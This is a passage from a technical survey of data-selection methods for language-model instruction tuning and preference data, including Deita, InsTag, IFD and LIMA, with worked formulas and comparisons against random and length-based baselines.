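The table gives one score per method, from a single training run. GPT-4's scores also vary between rounds of judging the same model, with averages from 6.38 to 6.49 over three rounds in the InsTag paper. Deita's lead of 0.09 over InsTag on the stronger pool is therefore weak evidence that Deita is better, but its leads of 0.43 and 0.64 over random selection are more convincing.

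The test of quality scores used the same design. Selecting by Deita's quality score, which comes from a 7-billion-parameter model, gave 6.19 on the stronger pool and 5.67 on the weaker one. Selecting the longest responses gave 5.94 and 5.65, so the quality score had almost no advantage over length on the weaker pool.

To test diversity, Liu and colleagues first narrowed each pool to examples with similar combined scores. The similarity filter then reached 6.17 and 4.68, compared with 5.82 and 4.34 for random selection. The filter seems to account for a fair part of Deita's advantage, and it would be just as easy to apply to preference prompts without quality or complexity scores.

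### 6,000 selected examples and 10,000 random pairs

LLaMA-1 13B trained on 6,000 examples selected using all three parts scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 when trained on 6,000 random examples. On the original AlpacaEval, which did not adjust for length, the win rates were 77.08% and 73.91%. Four of the researchers' colleagues compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the Deita model 34% of the time and the random-selection model 23% of the time, with 43% ties. Liu and colleagues also found that training on 3,000 selected examples matched training on the full pool on MT-Bench, and that performance eventually fell as they selected more.

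*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) independently tested selection methods with LLaMA-7B on four instruction-tuning datasets. Deita was the only method that consistently beat random selection on length-controlled AlpacaEval, though its lead shrank by nearly 15% as the subset grew to 10,000 examples. The best method also varied by benchmark. On three of the four datasets, scoring the data with Deita took longer than training on all of it. For Alpaca, scoring took 260 minutes and training took 120.

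Liu and colleagues also trained one of their models with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs. They drew the pairs at random, without using Deita scores, from the preference data for Zephyr, another open chat model, which came from the public dataset UltraFeedback. Their contribution was selecting instruction-tuning data, and they included the DPO model only as a reference point.

This model started from Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned on 6,000 Deita-selected examples. DPO raised its MT-Bench score from 7.22 to 7.55 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 80.78% to 90.06%. Zephyr, trained on 60,000 pairs, scored 7.34 and 90.60%. The comparison is loose because the two models had different instruction tuning, but it suggests that a random sixth of the pairs may be enough. Liu and colleagues did not test whether selecting pairs by Deita's scores works better than selecting them at random.

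### Counting intentions with InsTag

InsTag measures a prompt's complexity by counting its intentions. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to list these as short tags and explain each one, without giving it a fixed list to choose from. Across 17 datasets, this produced over 100,000 different tags, many of them variants such as "information request" and "request for information".

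Lu and colleagues cleaned up the tags by removing those that appeared fewer than 20 times, standardising spelling and word endings, and merging tags with similar meanings, which left 6,587. They also merged tags that nearly always appear together, such as "loop" and "for loop", because these would otherwise count twice. GPT-4 checked a sample and judged all the tags correct for 96% of prompts.

If $T_x$ is the set of tags on prompt $x$ and $T$ is the set of all tags, the two measures are

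$$c_{\text{tag}}(x) = |T_x|, \qquad D(S) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in S} T_x\right|}{|T|}.$$

InsTag measures a prompt's complexity by its number of tags, and a subset's diversity by the share of all tags that appear in it at least once. For example, a prompt tagged "food recommendation", "quantity" and "health" has a complexity score of 3, and a prompt tagged only "food recommendation" and "health" has a score of 2. Together they cover three tags, since the second prompt adds no new ones.

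The selection method goes through prompts from most tags to fewest and takes each one that has at least one tag not yet covered. At the end of the list, it clears the set of covered tags and repeats the process with the remaining prompts. From a pool of 306,044 examples, Lu and colleagues selected 6,000 that covered every tag and averaged 16.56 tags each, compared with 4.48 in the pool. LLaMA 13B trained on these examples scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, slightly above the 6.39 scored by Vicuna, which was trained on 125,000 examples.

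Deita's advantage over InsTag looks doubtful. Liu and colleagues report a score of 6.46 for Deita and 6.09 for a model they trained on InsTag-selected data, but the InsTag paper reports 6.44 with the same base model and source datasets. For tagging, Liu and colleagues used a smaller model that Lu and colleagues had released to imitate ChatGPT's tags, and their training settings also differed from the InsTag paper's.

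Lu and colleagues also varied complexity while holding diversity constant. They built ten subsets of 6,000 examples that each covered every tag but averaged between 6.7 and 16.6 tags per example. MT-Bench scores tended to rise with the tag count, although the trend was unclear between neighbouring subsets. All ten beat a randomly selected subset, but that subset covered only 71.9% of tags, so the comparison mixes the effects of complexity and diversity. In a separate test that fixed the average at 5 tags per example, scores also rose with tag coverage, but plateaued between about 50% and 90%.

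These experiments totaled the tags for each conversation, so many simple turns can produce a high count, just as they can produce a high summed score in Deita. Most of the evidence for both methods therefore comes from mixtures of short and long conversations. The scores may help less with a preference dataset of single prompts, where the number of turns doesn't vary.

### Complex wording and demanding tasks

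A prompt with more tags isn't always harder. The three tags in the example above belong to a real prompt from the InsTag paper that asks for three healthy breakfast foods, which almost any chat model can answer. The request "Factor $2^{67}-1$" would probably get one or two tags, yet finding the factors without a calculator takes a lot of work. A count also gives every tag the same weight. *TAG-INSTRUCT* (2025), which adds tags to make prompts harder, points out that "responsive design" makes a web-page task more demanding, whereas "simple styling" adds little.

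Deita's scores can rise without any change in the task. In the second version of the birthday prompt, the message is for someone who loves a particular kind of animal, such as dogs, cats or birds. The third version replaces these words with canines, felines and avians, and changes "passion" to "ardor". It asks for essentially the same message and is only six words longer, but it scores 4 instead of 2. The small model is trained on labels like these, so it can learn to treat unusual or technical vocabulary as complexity.

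The scorer probably also uses length as a shortcut. Five rewrites can add 50 to 100 words, so the harder versions in each set of six are usually longer. The birthday prompt, for example, grows from 9 words to 76. *LASER* (2025) found a strong correlation between Deita's complexity score and prompt length, but describes it only as an indication that the scorer relies on length. *UltraMedical* (2024) reports a similar correlation for difficulty ratings by GPT-3.5. It also notes that longer medical prompts often mention more entities and require reasoning over context, which makes them harder to answer.

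Deita's score must measure more than length, though, because selecting by prompt length worked much worse on the weaker pool. Length scored 4.00, almost a full point below random selection, while Deita scored 5.57.

Stacked constraints are harder to classify because they make a prompt longer and can also make the task harder. *Imag-Eval* (2026) separated the two effects by testing text-to-image models on prompts of similar length (50 to 77 tokens), and found that performance fell as the prompts combined more requirements. But extra detail can also make a task easier. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (2026) gave instructions to simulated household agents and found that the number of words or objects mentioned barely predicted whether the agents would succeed, with average correlations below 0.08. The amount of planning the task required was a better but still weak predictor, with an average correlation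 of 0.22.

For preference data, real constraints are more useful than elaborate wording because they give responses more ways to differ in quality, which replacing "dogs" with "canines" does not. Suppose a model meets any one requirement 80% of the time, independently of the others. With one requirement, all five sampled responses will meet it about 33% of the time ($0.8^5$), and the reward model will then have to choose between them on style. With five requirements, all five responses will meet all of them only 0.4% of the time ($0.8^{25}$).

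Human difficulty labels are only a partial check on this because, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out, they mostly reflect what people find hard. An easier check is to take a few hundred prompts and write two new versions of each, one with fancier wording but the same task, and one with an extra requirement in plain words and about the same length. If the scores of both versions rise by similar amounts, they are a poor guide to how demanding the prompts are.

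## Selecting without a judge: instruction-following difficulty and LIMA

AlpaGasus, Magpie, Deita and InsTag all start from a language model's ratings or tags of the data. Two other approaches from instruction tuning don't use a language model as a judge. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) uses only the probabilities that a model assigns to an existing response, and LIMA relies on people to find or write good examples.

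### Loss with and without the prompt

A model's loss on a response is high when the model finds its tokens improbable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, measured this loss twice, once with the prompt $x$ in front of the response $y$ and once with the response alone:

$$L(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad L(y) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_i \mid y_{<i}), \qquad \text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}.$$

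Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token $i$. If the loss is 1.2 with the prompt and 2.0 without it, the IFD is $1.2/2.0 = 0.60$. The next table has four real examples from Alpaca.

| Prompt | Response | Loss with prompt | Loss without | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a famous line from *Pride and Prejudice* | The opening sentence | 0.026 | 0.497 | 0.05 |
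| Name the emotion in "I'm so frustrated right now!!" | "Frustration" | 0.601 | 6.593 | 0.09 |
| Summarise a conversation about car maintenance | A paragraph close to the original | 0.599 | 1.667 | 0.36 |
| Briefly describe the coronavirus | A paragraph on the virus and its symptoms | 0.696 | 0.761 | 0.91 |

A low IFD means that the prompt makes the response much easier to predict. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can already follow the prompt and has little to learn from the example. An IFD just below 1 means that the prompt barely helps. They interpret this as difficulty and value these examples most. Above 1, the prompt makes the response harder to predict, so they assume that the prompt and response don't match and discard the example.

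The coronavirus example shows why "difficulty" is a questionable name. Describing the virus is easy, but the response names its topic in the first word, so a model can guess much of the rest without seeing the prompt, which raises the score. A vague prompt can also produce a high score because it does little to narrow down the response. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) treats a high IFD as a sign of an ambiguous or unhelpful instruction. Li and colleagues' data fit both the difficulty and the ambiguity interpretations. ChatGPT rated prompts from the top 5% of IFD scores higher for complexity, depth and required knowledge than prompts from the bottom 5%, but lower for clarity. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for writing hardware designs in the language Verilog, avoids the problem by using IFD only to drop examples that score 1 or more.

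Response length alone can also change the score. Suppose a prompt lowers the average loss on the first 10 tokens of a response from 5 to 1, and every later token has a loss of 1 with or without the prompt. A 10-token response then has an IFD of $1/5 = 0.20$. For a 200-token response, the prompt reduces the total loss by the same amount, but the average loss is 1 with the prompt and $(10 \times 5 + 190 \times 1)/200 = 1.2$ without it, so the IFD is 0.83.

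### Choosing 5% of Alpaca

The score also depends on the model that computes it. A base model that has never seen instruction data may gain little from any prompt, so Li and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B for one pass on 1,000 Alpaca examples. To choose them, they grouped the prompts into 100 clusters by their embeddings and took 10 examples from each. They used the trained model to compute the IFD of every Alpaca example, dropped those that scored above 1, and ranked the rest. They then trained the original LLaMA-7B on the top 5%, about 2,600 examples.

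Preliminary training helped, but 300 examples worked about as well as larger numbers. Scoring with the finished Alpaca model worked worse, and the subsets it picked did no better than the full dataset. Li and colleagues attribute this to the gap between a fully trained model and the raw model that will learn from the data. For preference training, this suggests computing IFD with the instruction-tuned model that DPO will train.

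GPT-4 preferred the model trained on 5% of the data to the original Alpaca, and so did people, by 49 to 26 with 25 ties. On WizardLM, a dataset with more complex prompts and better responses, the model trained on 10% of the data did about as well as the one trained on all of it. People preferred the 10% model by 37 to 31, with 32 ties, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 61.44%, compared with 61.99% for the full-data model.

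Li and colleagues also trained models on several other 5% subsets of Alpaca, including a random one. The table's average covers four benchmarks that need no judge, including ARC (school science questions) and MMLU. The last column shows on how many of 100 prompts people preferred the high-IFD model or its rival.

| Training data | Average | ARC | MMLU | High-IFD model preferred / rival preferred |
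|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 50.21 | 42.65 | 41.73 | 49 / 26 |
| Highest IFD, 5% | 52.06 | 53.92 | 36.51 | n/a |
| Random, 5% | 50.61 | 53.52 | 32.90 | 58 / 19 |
| Lowest IFD, 5% | 50.77 | 53.92 | 34.83 | 87 / 5 |
| Highest loss given the prompt, 5% | 47.51 | 51.45 | 35.41 | 76 / 9 |

The high-IFD model's higher average score than full Alpaca comes mostly from an 11-point gain on ARC. But the random and lowest-IFD subsets produce nearly the same gain, so high IFD can't be the cause. The high-IFD model's average is only 1.45 points above that of random selection.

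The model in the lowest-IFD row scores slightly better than the random one on the benchmarks, yet people almost never preferred it to the high-IFD model. A likely reason is that the subsets teach different kinds of answers. "Write story" is the most common verb and object in the top 5% of prompts by IFD, with 119 cases, and "rewrite sentence" is the most common in the bottom 5%, with 155. A model trained on one-line edits will probably give short answers to everything. IFD may therefore affect how much people like the answers more than it affects what the model can do.

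Like AlpaGasus, the high-IFD model was weak at maths and coding. On the maths questions in one test set, it won 21% of comparisons with Alpaca and lost 42%. Li and colleagues suspect that 7-billion-parameter models need more examples for these tasks than a 5% subset contains.

Tests by other researchers are less favourable. In the Deita comparison, IFD was about level with random selection on the stronger pool and far below it on the weaker one. *ProDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) again used Alpaca, with Llama2-7B, to compare IFD with its own method, which selects instruction-tuning examples whose gradients resemble DPO gradients on the target task. IFD was slightly ahead at 5% of the data and behind at larger fractions. It also selected longer responses, as the arithmetic above predicts. That was no advantage on the WizardLM test set, where the responses GPT-4 preferred were 7% shorter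 than the ones it rejected.

### Scoring with GPT-2

Computing IFD takes two passes of the model over every response, which is a lot of compute for a large dataset. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes the scores with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and skips the preliminary training.

They also changed the formula. *Superfiltering* divides perplexities instead of losses, and since perplexity is $e^{L}$, the score becomes

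$$\text{IFD}_{\text{ppl}}(x,y) = e^{\,L(y \mid x) - L(y)}.$$

The cut-off stays at 1, but the order of examples below it can change. The *Pride and Prejudice* example rises from 0.05 to 0.62, while the example with losses of 1.2 and 2.0 falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Anyone copying a threshold from another project therefore needs to know which formula it came from.

GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B ranked the examples in broadly similar order. The rank correlation of their IFD scores was 0.68 on Alpaca, 0.79 on the version of Alpaca with GPT-4's responses, and 0.80 on WizardLM. But selection uses only the top of the ranking, where the agreement was weaker. The two models' top 5% of Alpaca had 28% of their examples in common, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

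The next table compares LLaMA2-7B models trained on parts of Alpaca to one trained on all of it, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each score is 1 plus the net win rate (wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons), so 1 means an even match.

| Selection | 5% of data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| IFD from GPT-2 | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
| IFD from GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) | 1.096 | 1.197 | 1.156 |
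| IFD from LLaMA2-7B | 1.303 | 1.330 | 1.294 |

GPT-2's choices beat random selection at every size and took 8 minutes to compute, compared with 161 minutes for LLaMA2-7B. LLaMA2-7B's own scores still gave clearly better results. The two lists overlapped little, yet both beat random selection, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from a broad property of the examples that even GPT-2's probabilities reflect. Response length is an obvious candidate. The rest of the benefit seems to depend on matching the scorer to the model being trained.

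The benefit also shrank when the dataset's responses were better. On the original Alpaca, people preferred the model trained on the top 5% selected using GPT-2 to the full-data model by 50 to 32. With GPT-4's responses in the dataset, the result was 49 to 46.

### Chosen response, rejected response or both

One can compute the IFD of either response in a preference pair or compare the IFDs of the two. Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence summary of a landlord's email, and consider three possible responses with invented losses.

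| Response | Loss with prompt | Loss without | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct summary | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Summary with the wrong date | 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.45 |
| Stock refusal | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The IFD of the chosen response estimates how much the model still has to learn about producing that response from that prompt. This is closest to the original use of IFD, and it works best when the response comes from a person or a stronger model. An on-policy response usually has a fairly low loss given the prompt, because the model sampled its tokens as probable continuations. Differences in IFD between such responses therefore depend heavily on how predictable the responses are without the prompt, which is a poor measure of what the model has yet to learn.

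The IFD of the rejected response is more useful for checking whether that response is a real attempt at the task. A stock refusal reads much the same whatever the prompt, so its score is close to 1. The summary with the wrong date has a low score because it draws on the email. A high IFD is therefore a warning sign in a rejected response, although it would count in favour of an instruction-tuning example.

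Using both responses measures how much more strongly the prompt points to the chosen one. With the perplexity formula and response lengths $N_w$ and $N_l$, the difference in log IFD is

$$\log \text{IFD}_{\text{ppl}}(x,y_l) - \log \text{IFD}_{\text{ppl}}(x,y_w) = \frac{1}{N_w}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w)} - \frac{1}{N_l}\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_l)}.$$

This difference resembles the implicit reward margin in DPO, except that it averages over tokens and uses the same model without the prompt in place of the reference model. Unlike the DPO margin, it varies between pairs before training starts. But it measures relevance to the prompt, not quality. In the example, the refusal gives a much larger difference than the wrong date does, although the wrong date is the more instructive mistake. Ranking pairs by this difference would favour those that the model learns to separate almost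 at once.

Some evidence suggests that IFD is a poor guide to which of two versions of an example is better. *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (2024) had the model being trained choose between original and revised instruction data. Choosing by IFD alone gave a model that won 58 comparisons and lost 53, with 107 ties. A reversed score, based on how well the response predicts the prompt, gave 74 wins and 48 losses.

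*Instruction Quality Matters* also used IFD on preference data, to check whether rewriting instructions had improved results merely by making the tasks easier. The mean IFD rose from 0.64 to 0.68 after the rewriting, so the researchers concluded that easier tasks did not explain the improvement. That conclusion is reasonable, but IFD is so sensitive to the response that a rise of 0.04 is weak evidence about the difficulty of a task.

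### LIMA's 1,000 examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the idea of a small subset further. They trained LLaMA 65B, the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference data.

| Source | Examples | How Zhou and colleagues chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | Top-voted questions and answers, then automatic filters |
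| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | The same |
| wikiHow | 200 | A random category, then an article within it |
| Reddit writing prompts | 150 | By hand from the most upvoted posts |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | One random example from each of 50 tasks, some lightly edited |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | Prompts and answers written by hand |

In LIMA, 600 of the examples came from largely automatic sampling of websites that already had voting or moderation, though people often describe the dataset as hand-curated. On Stack Exchange, an answer needed a score of at least 10 and a length of 1,200 to 4,096 characters. The filters removed answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers, because these don't sound like an assistant. Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts with responses in a consistent style, so they also wrote their own answers in a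 uniform tone.

The researchers asked crowd workers to compare LIMA's responses with those of other systems on 300 prompts. LIMA's response was as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's response 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples. The researchers separately checked 50 of LIMA's responses and rated 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures.

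The test prompts were not entirely independent of the training data. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote most of the test prompts, but the researchers acknowledge that contact between the groups led to some shared assumptions.

### Quality, diversity and quantity

Zhou and colleagues then used LLaMA 7B to find out which properties of the data mattered. They trained on 2,000 examples at a time because smaller sets gave unstable results at this model size. ChatGPT graded the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

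To test quality, LIMA compared training on filtered Stack Exchange data with training on an unfiltered sample of the same size. ChatGPT scored the model trained on filtered data about half a point higher. The comparison is close to a matched random control, but it used only one training set per condition. The filter also removed every answer under 1,200 characters, so some of the gain could come from longer answers, which ChatGPT may have preferred.

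To test diversity, Zhou and colleagues compared training on filtered Stack Exchange data with training on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Stack Exchange data gave significantly better results, but they point out that the two sites differ in more than the variety of their prompts. To test quantity, they enlarged the filtered Stack Exchange set by as much as 16-fold and saw no improvement in the grades.

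Adding a few examples could still help a great deal when they covered something new. LIMA's original data contained no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when the researchers tested it in them. After they added 30 example dialogues and retrained the model, it failed in 1 of 46.

LIMA is good evidence that a strong base model can learn to behave like an assistant from a small set of varied prompts with consistently good responses, but it does not directly test how to choose prompts for preference data. Every LIMA prompt has one good response and no rejected one, so the experiments can't show which prompts produce informative pairs. Preference optimisation also normally starts from a model that has already learned the assistant style, which is most of what LIMA's 1,000 examples were meant to teach. The finding about varied prompts seems most likely to carry over,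 but it would still need to be tested with pairs.

### How much of alignment is style

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

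In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this on tasks with checkable answers. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the maths model got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses using LIMA's own judging prompt, it chose the LIMA model's response 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24% of the time.

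The judge, GPT-4o, strongly favoured the chat-style model even though that model was right less than a third as often as the other. This should worry anyone who selects preference data with a judge, although GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on questions that require combining several facts.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the errors of models trained on different amounts of task data. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found a similar split using a different method. Adding only the superficial part of alignment to a base model was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but left a gap on maths and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

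Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that much of this dispute comes from undefined terms. They measure the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that level with access to the model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

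A program can contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt, so measuring program length puts different kinds of evidence on one scale. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that short programs are enough for many tasks that would be very complex without the model. No one can compute the exact minimum length, but any working program gives an upper limit. Programs of about 150 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks, which covered maths, translation and instruction following.

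On this definition, needing more maths examples does not refute the hypothesis, since a few thousand can fit in a fairly short program. But the definition sets no limit on what counts as short. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that models with only pretraining could need programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, and that further training reduced the program length by several orders of magnitude. Later training may therefore make a large practical difference even if it adds little information compared with pretraining.

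Two papers from 2026 examine training after instruction tuning, which is closer to how preference data is used. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, a case study of how models handle randomness, reports that preference optimisation stayed within the range of outputs that instruction tuning had already selected. If that holds more widely, a prompt can be useful only when the instruction-tuned model already answers it well some of the time. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* found more room for improvement. Reinforcement learning improved the reasoning of a 1-billion-parameter model even when the supervised examples had taught it only the form of an answer. But that training rewarded answers that a program could verify. DPO on pairs ranked by a reward model has no such check, and if the reward model favours chat-style maths answers as GPT-4o does, more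 pairs could reinforce the style without improving the maths.

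## Checking a score against random selection, length and judge bias

Training on the top of a ranked list nearly always produces a working model, even if the ranking is worthless. To find out whether a score contributed anything, a researcher can run four checks, in this order:

1. Train on several random subsets of the same size.
2. Train on a subset that matches the selected one in length and task type.
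3. Repeat the ratings with a judge from a different model family.
4. Change the wording or formatting of some prompts without changing the task, and rate them again.

Most of the published evidence comes from instruction tuning, where random subsets have been surprisingly hard to beat.

### Several random subsets

A single random subset is an unreliable control because random subsets differ from one another. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew five random subsets of 10,000 examples from the roughly one million in OpenHermes 2.5 and trained Llama3-8B on each. The models' averages on benchmarks that need no judge ranged from 51.64 to 54.01. A selection method could therefore beat one random subset by two points and still score below another.

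Suppose the scores of $m$ random subsets have standard deviation $s$. If selection is no better than one more random draw, its lead over their mean has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}}.$$

For the five Llama3-8B scores, $s$ is 0.92 and the standard error is about 1.0. With so few draws, a lead must be at least about 2.8 points to be significant at the 5% level. For comparison, the high-IFD subset of Alpaca beat its single random control by 1.45 points, though on different benchmarks.

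Xia and colleagues tested six methods that need no outside judge, including IFD, on OpenHermes and on 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. They used two base models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, which gives 24 comparisons against five random subsets. A method no better than random would beat all five subsets one time in six, or about 4 times in 24. The six methods did so 5 times and fell below all five 10 times, including three times for IFD. The paper also reports significance tests with p-values between 0.30 and 0.92, but these seem to pool scores from very different benchmarks, which would hide small differences between methods.

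Random selection probably works well because it preserves the variety of the pool. When Xia and colleagues grouped OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each, IFD's average with Llama3-8B rose from 48.69 to 51.07. The average for selecting the examples least predictable to the model rose from 47.59 to 52.52. But none of the four methods they combined with clustering reached the mean of the random subsets with either model.

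They left out AlpaGasus and Deita because rating a million examples with an outside model costs too much. Diddee and Ippolito included both in tests on four pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples, with three random draws. Deita consistently led on AlpacaEval, but the other results were unstable. On Dolly, IFD was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples and the worst for choosing 10,000. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on the average of several benchmarks. A method's win rate on AlpacaEval also poorly predicted its accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey verifiable instructions.

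Diddee and Ippolito built another control from examples that none of the methods had chosen, and it usually did worse than everything else. So the methods seem to find something of value. But this control is easier to beat than a plain random subset, because removing all the examples the methods chose leaves a poorer pool.

Whether a method beats random selection can also depend on how the random sample is drawn. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected 326,000 examples for Llama 2 7B from a pool of 5.8 million, most of which came from two sources. Plain random selection averaged 44.5 over seven benchmarks, and random selection that drew equally from every source averaged 47.5. A method that uses the embedding model NV-Embed scored 45.3, so it beat plain random selection but not the balanced version. Four of the six methods scored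 below balanced random selection. But with a newer pool and Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of random selection scored about the same.

The best method in that study, RDS+, averaged 50.9. It picks examples whose internal representations in the model resemble those of sample questions from the target tasks, so it measures relevance to a goal instead of general quality. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026) also supports selecting for a stated goal. It tested DataMaster, a language-model agent that adapts its selection strategy to the request and the data, in 18 single-domain settings. DataMaster beat random selection in all of them, by 3.47 to 9.94 points. Its developers ran these tests themselves, and *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) points out that studies of this kind differ so much in their pools, budgets and algorithms that their results are hard to compare.

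General-purpose selection can also beat random selection, especially on small, noisy pools. On Alpaca, *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that random subsets of 1% to 15% always did worse than the full dataset, while its own selection did better. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) used the same training settings, subset size and evaluation for every method. Its selection beat the best of the alternatives, which included random selection and IFD, by 2% to 3% with one model and 1% to 2% with another. These gains are relative, so on an average score of 50, a 2% gain is one point, about the size of the random variation in the Llama3-8B results above.

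### Length and task type

If a score favours long examples and long examples train better models, the score will look useful even if it measures nothing but length. In an invented example, a team trains a model on each of eight sets of 5,000 prompts that differ in length and complexity score, and records how many points each model scores above or below models trained on random sets.

| Prompt length | Complexity score | Usefulness of the two sets | Mean |
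|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | −2, 0 | −1 |
| Short | 4 | −2, 0 | −1 |
| Long | 4 | 0, +2 | +1 |
| Long | 6 | 0, +2 | +1 |

Across all eight sets, the correlation between score and usefulness is 0.50, and sets that score 6 are on average two points more useful than sets that score 2. Among prompts of the same length, however, the score makes no difference. The partial correlation, which holds length fixed, confirms this. With $s$ for score, $u$ for usefulness and $\ell$ for length,

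$$r_{su\cdot\ell} = \frac{r_{su} - r_{s\ell}\,r_{u\ell}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{s\ell}^2)(1-r_{u\ell}^2)}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.71 \times 0.71}{0.50} \approx 0.$$

Selecting prompts by score gives better sets here, but selecting them by word count would too, and that takes almost no compute. Complexity may still matter, because demanding tasks often take more words to describe, so holding length fixed can remove part of what the score is meant to measure.

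With real data, the equivalent control pairs each selected prompt with a random one of the same task type and about the same length. If a model trained on the matched prompts does just as well, the score adds nothing beyond length and task type. Matching on task type matters because a filter can unintentionally change the mix of topics, as AlpaGasus did when it removed most of Alpaca's coding examples.

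A simpler test is to train on the longest examples. *OnceSelect* (2026), which selects data for models that handle images and text, includes this comparison to check whether its gains come just from choosing examples with more tokens. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) shows how strong this baseline can be. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses and compared it with models trained on all of Alpaca, on LIMA, and on the 1,000 examples that an AlpaGasus-style grader rated highest. GPT-4 judged the responses to 1,030 instructions and preferred the longest-response model to all three. Against LIMA, it won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%. Yet most of the 1,000 longest examples had a grade of 3.5, below AlpaGasus's cut-off of 4.5.

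GPT-4's judgments might reflect a bias toward long answers, so Zhao and colleagues ran several further tests. Using Google's PaLM-2 as the judge gave the same result. People who were told to ignore length also preferred the longest-response model to the full-Alpaca model in 71.0% of 425 comparisons. The longest-response model beat the LIMA model too, although their answers were about equally long. The Alpaca and AlpaGasus models still lost when they were forced to write at least 150 tokens, but this is a weak test because a model that can't stop will probably pad its answer. In a fairer test, the researchers changed the prompts given to Mistral-7B models to make their answers closer in length, and the longest-response model won again.

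Selecting the longest responses did not always work best. With Llama-2-13B, LIMA was the better training set. On AlpacaEval 2, AlpaGasus-style selection from Evol-Instruct, a dataset with better responses than Alpaca, scored 4.32%, while the longest responses scored 4.09%. The main comparisons don't include a random subset of 1,000 examples, so they show that selecting by length is competitive with quality ratings and hand curation, but not how much better any of the three is than random selection.

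Xia and colleagues compared random selection with clustering each pool and selecting by token length within the clusters. With Llama3-8B, selecting by length beat the best of five random subsets by 2.2 points on OpenHermes and 1.2 on WildChat. With Qwen2-7B, it matched the random mean on one pool and fell slightly below it on the other. None of the benchmarks uses a judge, so judge bias can't explain the gains, and long examples can help some models.

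All these studies measured the length of the response or of the whole example. Someone who selects prompts before sampling new responses can measure only the prompt's length, which could affect training quite differently.

### Errors in the ratings

In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had three models rate the same 300,000 instruction-tuning examples from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini spread its ratings out, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a large share of the examples a 3. Some ratings were wrong. A person gave a 1 to a response stating that Donald Trump had not been shot in 2024, but GPT-4 gave it a 5, presumably because the shooting came after its training data.

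Without human labels for the whole pool, Pang and colleagues had to estimate the judges' errors indirectly. They describe each judge by the probabilities

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{judge gives } j \mid \text{true score is } i),$$

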